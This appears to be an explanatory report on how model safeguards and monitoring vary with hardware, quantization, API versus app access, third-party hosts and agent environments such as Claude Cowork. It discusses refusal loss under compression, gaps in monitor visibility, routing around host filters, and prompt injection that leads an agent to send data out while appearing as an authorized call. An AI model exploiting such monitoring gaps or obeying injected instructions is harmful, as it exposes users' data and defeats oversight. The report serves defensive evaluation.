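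Anthropic added a workaround for the mismatch. In late August 2025, it deployed code that corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

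| Bug | Where it occurred | Models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Mainly Anthropic's own service, slightly on Bedrock and Vertex AI | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing from September 4 |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers for Anthropic's own service | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back September 2; new tests for unexpected characters |
| Compiler error | TPU servers for Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Rolled back from September 4; exact search and more 32-bit arithmetic |

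Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of servers. These missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of 500 questions right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, four questions are affected. Getting all four wrong would lower the score by less than a percentage point, while chance alone moves it by about 1.3 points. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms varied across platforms without suggesting a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

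Anthropic reported that the quality of Claude's responses fell, but did not report any change in how often Claude refused harmful requests. A bug that drops the most likely token could in principle drop the first word of a refusal, but the postmortem gives no example of this.

The incident does show that a software update can make a model behave differently on chips that used to give equivalent results. Two of the bugs occurred only on TPUs, so tests of the same models on NVIDIA GPUs would not have found them. Changing only the chip may matter much less. When Pape and colleagues repeated their comparison of inference engines on a second type of NVIDIA GPU, the largest gap between engines was 17.2 percentage points, close to the original 16.6. They concluded that the gaps came from the software. But both chips were NVIDIA's, so the result is weak evidence about moving from a GPU to a TPU or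 a phone.

These differences were all accidental, but Pape and colleagues cite research showing that someone can deliberately build a model to behave differently on different platforms.

### Storing a model in fewer bits

Moving to a cheaper chip often means compressing the model by storing its weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

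In its simplest form, quantization divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps. With $b$ bits and a range from −1 to 1, the steps are $2/(2^b-1)$ wide, which is about 0.008 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.300 rounds to 0.302 at 8 bits and 0.333 at 4 bits. If one unusually large weight stretches the range to between −8 and 8, the steps become eight times as wide for every weight in the group.

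Common methods such as AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to help preserve a model's general performance when reducing its numerical precision. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that these methods may not preserve refusals, because safety doesn't necessarily depend on the same information as ordinary tasks.

The study tested six models on 100 harmful requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. In the table, "lost" is the number of requests that a model refused at 16 bits but not after compression. "Gained" is the number it refused only after compression, calculated from the total number of changed answers.

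| Model | Lost at 8 bits | Gained at 8 bits | Lost at 4 bits | Gained at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but their results don't support this for quantization. At 4 bits, the six models stopped refusing 34 requests and started refusing 46, and only Gemma refused less often overall. The scoring also counted any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning would have counted as one. The experiment does show that compression changed which requests a model refused, by up to 22 in 100.

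### Large losses in some models, little change in others

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses. It compares 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In the three most precise of its six compressed llama.cpp formats, which range from about 8 bits per weight down to 2, refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points, as scored by an AI judge. But 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, all at 4 bits, refused 12 to 68 percentage points less often, while their text quality scores stayed stable or improved.

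The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. Its score on BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, rose by 8.5 points. A team that tested safety only if quality had fallen would have approved this version. The rise is odd because quantization discards information. It may mean that this version differed from the original in some other way, such as how the software prepared its prompts. For Mistral 7B, where quality barely changed, the refusal rate fell by 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers, but all the cases that Kadadekar had marked as dangerous remained.

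Other experiments found little change at lower precision. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at 16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ and 4 bits with AWQ, and collected about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16 bits. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature was a bigger concern than quantization. At a temperature of 1.0, the share of unstable decisions reached 53% for the most vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed little. Quantization and high temperature mostly didn't make each other's effects worse.

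*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports a third comparison. Gemma 7B answered 92.9% of English jailbreak prompts safely before compression, and between 92.4% and 93.7% after compression with four of the five methods. With the fifth, SmoothQuant, 99.8% of the answers were invalid and none were unsafe, so reporting only the rate of unsafe answers would have made a model that no longer worked look perfectly safe.

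Different measures help explain why the studies disagree. Kadadekar counted refusals, whereas Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks. A confused reply from a compressed model is neither, because it doesn't refuse the request or give the attacker anything useful. The studies also used different models, and two people can make different 4-bit versions of the same model.

Compressing a model to 8 bits usually changes it little, while compressing it to 4 bits is risky, with results that depend on the model and the method. Integrators should test the exact compressed file and count refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately. A change in how the model phrases its refusals is also a useful warning. In Kadadekar's tests, versions that refused less than the original tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A screening score based on this variation flagged all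 ten of the worst versions, although Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same data.

### Compressing the model's working memory

An operator can reduce precision without changing the weights. While generating an answer, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than anything else when the conversation is long. Inference engines can store this cache at lower precision if the operator changes a setting. The model file stays the same, so comparing it with the tested file won't reveal the change.

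In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed only the KV cache of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3%. Gemma 2 9B was safe at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits. No bit width below 16 suited every model.

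Operators usually check for damage by measuring perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts ordinary text. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so this check would have missed the lost refusals. It would have caught Qwen's collapse, because Qwen's predictions had also become useless.

The number of bits can also be misleading. Qwen lost 0.2% of its refusals in a simulation that used 8 bits with evenly spaced steps. Xu and colleagues then used vLLM on NVIDIA chips to test two 8-bit floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to cover a wider range and so have fewer left for precision. Qwen lost 7.1% of its refusals with one format and 30.3% with the other. An inventory that recorded only "8-bit cache" would not distinguish between these three cases.

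Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to a small number of cached values that the model needs to refuse. In some models, much larger neighbouring values stretch the range and force the important ones into a few coarse steps, as one large weight does in the example above. Using a separate scale for each small group of values helps in these models. In others, a few layers need full precision. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory than compressing everything. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model.

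### Guard models on phones

A guardrail that runs on a phone keeps what is on the user's screen private, but it has to be compressed to fit into the phone's memory. Guard models can remain accurate after compression. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) was seven times smaller than the uncompressed version and classified English text more accurately, although it did worse in three of eight other languages.

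In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a newer guard that checks each action an AI agent proposes to take on a phone. They ran the same 2-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on a server and at 4 bits on a phone with a Snapdragon chip. The table also includes Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model that runs in the cloud.

| Guard | Violations recognised and blocked | Violations allowed | Harmless tasks interrupted |
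|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGrail, 16 bits, server | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| MobileGrail, 4 bits, phone | 71.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% |

The share of violations that the guard recognised and blocked barely changed on the phone, but the number it let through rose by about a sixth. It also interrupted fewer harmless tasks, which suggests that it became slightly more permissive overall. The chip, engine and precision all changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it measures the change an integrator would actually make. Choosing a small model reduced protection far more than compressing it did.

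Zhang and colleagues also report that MobileGrail stops 76.2% of violations, but that figure comes from a version with an extra stage of training, run at full precision. Their phone measurements used the version without that extra training. An integrator who quoted 76.2% for a phone would be citing the score of a version that wasn't the one measured on phones.

### Other users of the same chip

Chips also differ in how well they separate the programs that share them. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast workspace. It affected some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it on the NVIDIA, Intel and Arm chips they tested. On one AMD card running a 7-billion-parameter model, the flaw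 leaked about 181 MB per answer, enough to reconstruct the text. An attacker had to run a program on the same GPU, for example from another app on the same phone or as another user of a shared workstation.

Whether a device received a fix depended on its model and software. Apple fixed its newest chips at the time, the M3 and A17, but the researchers found that an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for their own products. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running at the same time. An administrator has to turn this mode on, so two machines with the same AMD card and driver can differ in how well they protect private data.

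In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that one user of a GPU could also alter another user's data. Their attack, GPUHammer, flipped single bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, and one flipped bit could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to below 1%. The researchers measured accuracy, not refusals, but Li and colleagues warn that bit errors could also disable safety behaviour.

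Li and colleagues expect bit flips to do more damage in compressed models, because each weight has fewer bits, but this depends on the number format. In a 16-bit floating-point weight, flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer weight, a flip can't move the value outside the format's range, so a single error may do less harm.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors. NVIDIA recommended turning it on in response to GPUHammer. On the A6000 it was off by default, and the researchers found that it slowed AI workloads by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. With it on, the running model can keep the same weights as the tested one even if a bit in memory flips. An attack that flips several bits close together could still defeat the error correction.

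### What confidential computing leaves out

Ordinary isolation between customers still requires them to trust the company that runs the server. Confidential computing reduces how much they need to trust it. The hardware encrypts or isolates data while a program uses it, and signs a statement of which software is running. The customer can check that statement before sending anything. NVIDIA has offered this on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Li and colleagues recommend it for models that run across several machines, because the intermediate results that pass between them can reveal a user's prompt. Confidential computing also supplies the kind of hardware evidence that the proof-checking Airlock described earlier relies on.

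The technology keeps data secret and verifies which software is running, but it does not control how that software behaves. A compressed model that has lost some of its refusals will answer the same harmful requests inside the protected environment as outside it. The operator can also still switch the machine off, and vendors generally exclude such denial of service from their guarantees.

Intel and AMD also exclude attackers who can physically tamper with the memory hardware from their protections. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recorded traffic between the processor and memory of servers that used Intel's and AMD's protections, and recovered signing keys. An attacker with such keys could make an unprotected machine appear protected, including to customers of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Intel and AMD replied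 that physical attacks were outside the scope of their protection. A bank that rents a confidential GPU can therefore keep its prompts from an administrator who logs in remotely, but it still depends on the data centre to control who can open the server.

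## Which safeguards are missing when the same model is reached another way?

Anthropic and OpenAI put the most safeguards around a model in their own apps. A developer who uses the model through an API keeps the training and at least some of the maker's filters, but not the app's instructions or features. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the training.

### Five layers around a model

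Training is the only safeguard inside the model's weights. The system prompt contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Classifiers screen requests and answers. Account checks limit who may use the model and for what. Product rules set what the app does regardless of what the model writes, such as showing a notice beside an answer.

Anthropic's protections for elections rely on most of these layers. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints evenly, and the system prompt on Claude.ai explicitly instructs it to do so. Classifiers screen for misuse, such as attempts to spread false voting information. When a user asks about registration or polling places, Claude.ai also shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works.

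Account checks matter more in biology and cybersecurity, where passing one can loosen the other safeguards, so two people using the same model from the same company can have different protection. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar programme that gives verified people access to frontier models for cyber defence.

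An integrator that uses Claude through the API has to replace some of these layers. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the prompt in its apps don't apply to the API, so the integrator writes its own prompt or uses none. The banner is a Claude.ai feature. Anthropic advises API customers to consider requiring accounts, suspending users who repeatedly break the rules, and, if they need tighter control, limiting people to a set of approved prompts. It also offers them extra safety filters for free on request.

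A cloud company that resells the model may add its own protections. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse in requests to every Claude model Google hosts. This classifier is separate from the filters Anthropic supplies with the models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that Amazon may run its own classifiers on other companies' models, and that no human reviews what they find.

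Every route includes the model's training, so the table shows who supplies each of the other layers. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, but they are not the models behind ChatGPT.

| Route | System prompt | Classifiers | Checks on end users | Product rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, including the election banner |
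| Claude API | Integrator | Anthropic, with extra filters on request | Integrator | Integrator |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Integrator | Anthropic and Google | Integrator | Integrator |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Integrator | Amazon, plus any guardrails the integrator sets up | Integrator | Integrator |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, including official voting information |
| OpenAI API | Integrator | OpenAI | Integrator | Integrator |
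| OpenAI models on Azure | Integrator | Microsoft, adjustable by the integrator | Integrator | Integrator |
| gpt-oss weights | Host | Host | Host | Host |

Where the table lists "integrator" or "host", the layer may not exist. Some protections still apply outside the app. For example, OpenAI adds an invisible watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API, because the watermark is part of the image.

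Anthropic's April tests suggest how many failures are left for the outer layers to catch. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 single election requests, half of them harmful, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence campaigns, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. Anthropic said that monitoring and its system prompt reduce the risk further once the models are deployed. It gave no figure for the prompt's contribution, so integrators can't tell how much protection they lose without the prompt.

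### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

In autumn 2026, testers and Anthropic disagreed about whether these missing layers had affected a test of voting information. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered 63 close races and copied the wording of popular Google searches. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) gave interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which came out on October 26, eight days before the midterms.

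In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or old information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

McQue (2026) reported the results for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of their research through an API. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the testers replied that they had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

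Both statements could be true. A voter who gets a wrong deadline on Claude.ai may also see the banner, which leads to the right one. Through the API, the same voter would see only the wrong deadline. A test that scores only the text of the answers would rate both routes the same, even though the voter on Claude.ai had more protection.

Other layers can change the text itself. Web search is probably the most important for voting deadlines, because a model without it has to rely on training data that may predate the current rules. In Anthropic's April evaluations, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. In the API, an integrator has to turn search on. A lack of search probably doesn't explain most of the errors, though, because the testers counted about ten citations per answer across the seven services.

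The published error rate doesn't show how well Claude.ai performed. If a share $a$ of Claude's answers came through the API, with error rate $e_A$, and the rest came from the web with error rate $e_W$, then

$$a\,e_A + (1-a)\,e_W = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The testers didn't give $a$ in their announcement. If $a$ was one half, Claude.ai could have matched ChatGPT's 10% only if the API was wrong 57% of the time, which seems unlikely. If $a$ was nine tenths, the API would have needed to be wrong only 36% of the time. The testers' internal comparison is therefore the main evidence against Anthropic's explanation.

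Outsiders can't judge that comparison without knowing how many answers it covered. If the testers checked 100 answers from each route and a third were wrong, chance alone could produce a difference of about 13 percentage points between the routes' error rates. They would need roughly 700 answers from each route to reduce that to about 5 points.

The date of a comparison also matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both changing their products in October. In the middle of the month, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would start using Democracy Works' database to answer voting questions later that month. By October 20, OpenAI had built the same organisation's data into ChatGPT. A comparison from early October would have missed these additions. Many voters also asked their questions later. Anthropic's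 *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a one-week sample in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

A larger comparison with published dates could settle whether Claude.ai gave more accurate answers than the API. The API results would still matter, because voters also use chatbots that other companies build on Claude. If Anthropic is right about the missing safeguards, those voters may have gotten the worse answers.

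An earlier election test also had this limitation. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June, five of them through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. They warned that APIs may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. With web search on, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of ordinary voting questions in English accurately and completely, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude figure doesn't confirm the one-in-three error rate, because many of the remaining answers were correct but incomplete. But the gap between the models suggests that Claude's weaker result in October was not only due to how it was accessed, since both models answered through an API in this test.

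NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, all except Gemini gave NPR's fictional liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve such answers. Changes to those instructions don't apply to the API, so a developer using the API who wants the same improvement has to write their own.

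### Three changes to Claude Code

A product can also get worse while the API stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the related product Claude Cowork, and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

| Change | Dates | Models | Sessions affected |
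|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
| System prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those that used the new prompt |

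On April 1, a developer using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code who had set the effort back to high and worked without long breaks would have noticed nothing. A colleague who kept the default effort and resumed a session after a long break would have had less reasoning and a more forgetful agent. Someone who called the model through the API would have had neither problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users therefore reported very different symptoms.

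Only the first change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic had explained to users in the product. Anthropic made it to shorten long waits that made the program seem frozen. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The third was an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic tested that instruction for several weeks and found no problem. In a broader set of evaluations run later, both Opus models scored 3% lower on one evaluation.

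Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the deletion bug, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. The company now plans to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code, test every change to its system prompt on each model, and introduce riskier changes gradually.

These faults affected the quality of Claude's work, and Anthropic didn't report that they weakened its refusals. But a careless edit to a system prompt could weaken a safety instruction in the same way, and a safety test run only through the API would miss it. To find out what users get, testers should test the version of the product those users have.

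### Downloaded weights and their hosts

An organisation that runs a downloaded model has to build its own versions of any safeguards that aren't in the weights. In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that some developers and companies will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in its API and products. OpenAI calls the document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the models into many systems.

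As OpenAI acknowledges, it also can't add protections to these open-weight models or revoke access after release, and a determined attacker can retrain them to stop refusing. If OpenAI finds a weakness in a classifier on its own servers, it can update the classifier for everyone there, but anyone else hosting the models has to install a better filter themselves.

One option for the host is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI. A traditional classifier learns a fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy usually means retraining it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads whatever written policy the host supplies and reasons about whether a text violates it. The host can change the rules by editing a document. The reasoning takes time, and OpenAI recommends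 the model where speed matters less than good, explainable decisions.

Hosts of the same open model also differ in how they run it. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same competition mathematics problems across a range of hosts. The model scored about 93% on several of them but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been using an older version of vLLM that ran every request at medium reasoning effort, regardless of the setting requested. Moonshot AI published a test for hosts of its Kimi K2 model after seeing how much they varied.

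The Azure result shows that an integrator can ask for one setting and get another without an error message. It doesn't show that any host's version was less safe, because the test measured mathematical ability. The host also chooses the engine defaults and compression, which can affect refusals.

A routing service such as OpenRouter makes it harder to know which host is responsible, because it can send requests for an open model to any of several hosts, depending on price and availability, unless the integrator restricts the choice. Suppose it sends 20% of requests, at random, to a host with no filter on harmful requests. A user who sends the same forbidden request ten times has an 89% chance of reaching that host at least once ($1 - 0.8^{10}$), so the other hosts' filters would do little to stop a persistent user. An integrator can avoid this by naming the permitted hosts or by running its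 own filter before requests reach the router.

### Should integrators be able to change safeguards?

Integrators have good reasons to want control. A filter designed for the general public can block a poison-control centre from discussing overdoses or a moderation team from analysing the threats it has to remove. The verification programmes for biologists and cyber defenders exist because the standard safeguards hinder legitimate work.

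Integrators can also use their control to be stricter than the model's maker. AWS says Bedrock customers can define topics for the model to avoid, set content filter thresholds and choose which personal details to remove. An election office could restrict its chatbot to the office's published rules, which would probably make its answers about deadlines more reliable than a general chatbot's.

The main objection is that people who use the finished product can't tell which safeguards the integrator removed, though they bear much of the risk. An app may truthfully advertise that it runs on Claude, and a customer who knows Claude.ai may expect the same protection. Nothing on the screen shows that the election banner is missing or that the integrator wrote a different system prompt, and the answers will usually sound just as confident.

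Integrators can disclose whether their app screens answers, or where its voting information comes from, without giving an attacker much help. They have a fair reason to keep filter thresholds private, because publishing those could help people evade the filters. Anthropic already publishes a version of the core system prompt for its apps, although many chats use a different one.

The case for letting companies control their own filters is weaker when the harm falls on people outside the product. A company that loosens a filter on medical language mostly affects its own users, whom it can inform. Informing users would not protect a child in an abusive image or the target of a cyberattack. Google's image classifier covers every Claude model on its platform, which is sensible for harms of this kind because the protection doesn't depend on each integrator remembering to add it.

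## What can a monitor see in each environment?

A monitor on an AI agent prevents harm only if the agent's actions reach it, it recognises the harmful ones, and a person or program responds in time. Let $c$ be the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor, $r$ the share of those that it recognises, and $t$ the share of those that someone then stops in time. The monitor prevents a share

$$c \times r \times t$$

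of the harmful actions. With values of 90%, 80% and 50%, it prevents 36%. If a company moves the agent somewhere from which only 10% of its actions reach the monitor, the figure falls to 4%, although the monitor is as accurate as before. A classifier's published catch rate describes only $r$. The other two values depend mostly on where the system runs.

### Why security software can't look inside Cowork's virtual machine

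Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make, and it alerts a security team to suspicious patterns. EDR software gets this information from the computer's operating system.

Suppose Claude Cowork runs a Python script in its local virtual machine, and the script opens 200 files and starts three other programs. The virtual machine's own Linux kernel handles all of this, so macOS or Windows has no record of the script or the programs. Anthropic says Cowork appears to endpoint detection and response (EDR) software as "an opaque hypervisor process" (a hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines). Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed, and companies' security teams raised it when they evaluated the product.

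Since Anthropic moved the Cowork agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, local sessions have read files, fetched web pages and run local MCP servers directly on the computer, where EDR software can in principle observe them. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, and local sessions remain only for existing desktop deployments. EDR software can't observe a cloud session, except perhaps when the session uses the desktop app to open a local file. Administrators can turn cloud sessions off and keep local ones.

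### What exported logs restore

A company can recover some of this information by having Cowork send records to its own systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry data. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the records cover prompts, tool calls, connected folders and approval decisions. A shared identifier links everything Claude did in response to one prompt, so an investigator who finds a damaged file can trace the damage to the original request.

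Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters the address of a collector, the server that receives the records. Even then, current versions of the desktop app send only metadata by default. The record of a tool call includes the tool's name and whether the call succeeded, but not the command or the file path. To get those details, the company must install a policy on each device. The policy doesn't affect sessions that employees start on the web or in the mobile app, which always send only metadata.

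| Cowork activity | What EDR software on the computer can observe | What exported logs contain with full capture on |
|---|---|---|
| File tools and MCP servers on the computer | The programs and their file access | Tool calls with their details |
| Code in the local virtual machine | Only the virtual machine's process | The commands Claude ran |
| Cloud session from the desktop app | At most, the app's own activity | Tool calls with their details |
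| Cloud session from the web or mobile app | At most, the desktop app's activity | Metadata only |

The export can also leave out cloud sessions without any obvious sign. Anthropic's servers send the records for these sessions, so the collector must be reachable from the public internet. If its address doesn't meet the requirements in Anthropic's technical reference, no records arrive from cloud sessions, but the administrator can still save the settings, and sessions on employees' computers can still send records. The security team might reasonably assume that the records they receive cover every session. They could find the gap by running one session of each kind and checking that its records arrive.

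Even fully detailed logs contain less than endpoint detection and response (EDR) software would normally collect. They show that Claude ran a script, but may not show which files the script opened. Harmful actions can also look normal in the logs. Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions in a tool's output have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them.

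Enterprise customers can now also retrieve Cowork session transcripts for review through Anthropic's Compliance API. In June 2026, Anthropic told administrators that neither this API nor its audit logs covered Cowork, so a company that assessed Cowork then should repeat the assessment.

### Why a fast log is not live monitoring

In May, Anthropic's engineers distinguished Cowork's log exports from live monitoring, but the company's current documentation calls the export "a real-time stream". The product may have changed, but even a log that arrives within seconds can be too late to stop a tool, because Cowork records the tool's result only after it has finished. Nightfall, a data-security company, uses the export because its own hooks can't run in Cowork, and its guide *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)* describes the export as "monitor-only".

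Suppose a record arrives after 5 seconds, a rule raises an alarm 10 seconds later, and an analyst needs 10 minutes to respond. The analyst can stop an agent's two-hour upload of a large archive with more than 90% of the data still unsent, but a folder that the agent deletes in one second is gone before the record arrives.

Preventing the deletion requires a check that runs before it. Cowork has one in its automatic approval mode, where a classifier reviews certain tool calls. If the classifier is unavailable or gives no usable verdict, Cowork denies the call. The exported records include the verdict, so a security team can count how often the classifier was unavailable.

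### Isolation against visibility

Without a virtual machine, a coding agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the computer, where endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can observe them. Running them in a virtual machine limits what they can reach but hides them from that software.

Isolation is usually worth more than visibility for protecting the rest of the computer, because it works even if nobody recognises an attack or responds to it. Visibility is most valuable where isolation doesn't help, which is against harm inside the folders the user has connected or through network destinations the company allows. The researcher who got Cowork to upload documents to another person's Anthropic account used an allowed destination.

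A company that builds its own virtual machine can install monitoring software inside it, or record file changes and network traffic at its boundary. Boundary records are less detailed, but they remain trustworthy even if the agent takes control of the virtual machine. Anthropic advises companies whose compliance rules depend on endpoint visibility to address that requirement before deploying Cowork.

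Monitoring also varies between computers that don't use a virtual machine. The Linux kernel's documentation for Landlock describes logging controls that arrived with Linux 6.15. On older kernels, Landlock can block a forbidden file access without leaving an audit record, so the security team wouldn't learn that an agent had tried. macOS and Windows don't have Landlock, so monitoring there needs a different source of events. Cowork's export also depends on the app version, and cloud sessions need a newer version than local sessions. A company can record the kernel and app versions on each machine and upgrade those that can't supply the events it needs.

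### What the model's developer can review

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also look for misuse, but they can review conversations later only if someone has stored them. Storage matters because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has caught several attacks on customers only by comparing requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the company's document.

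Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers' accounts are twice as likely as ordinary ones to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which is far too low to justify suspending anyone. Fourteen of them, if independent, multiply the odds by $2^{14}$, or 16,384, which makes an attacker more likely than not. A developer that keeps no history can still screen requests as they arrive, but it has to judge each one alone.

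In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements and also applied on other companies' platforms. Businesses with sensitive data objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement by September 2. Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* noted that OpenAI had continued to offer zero retention to approved business customers.

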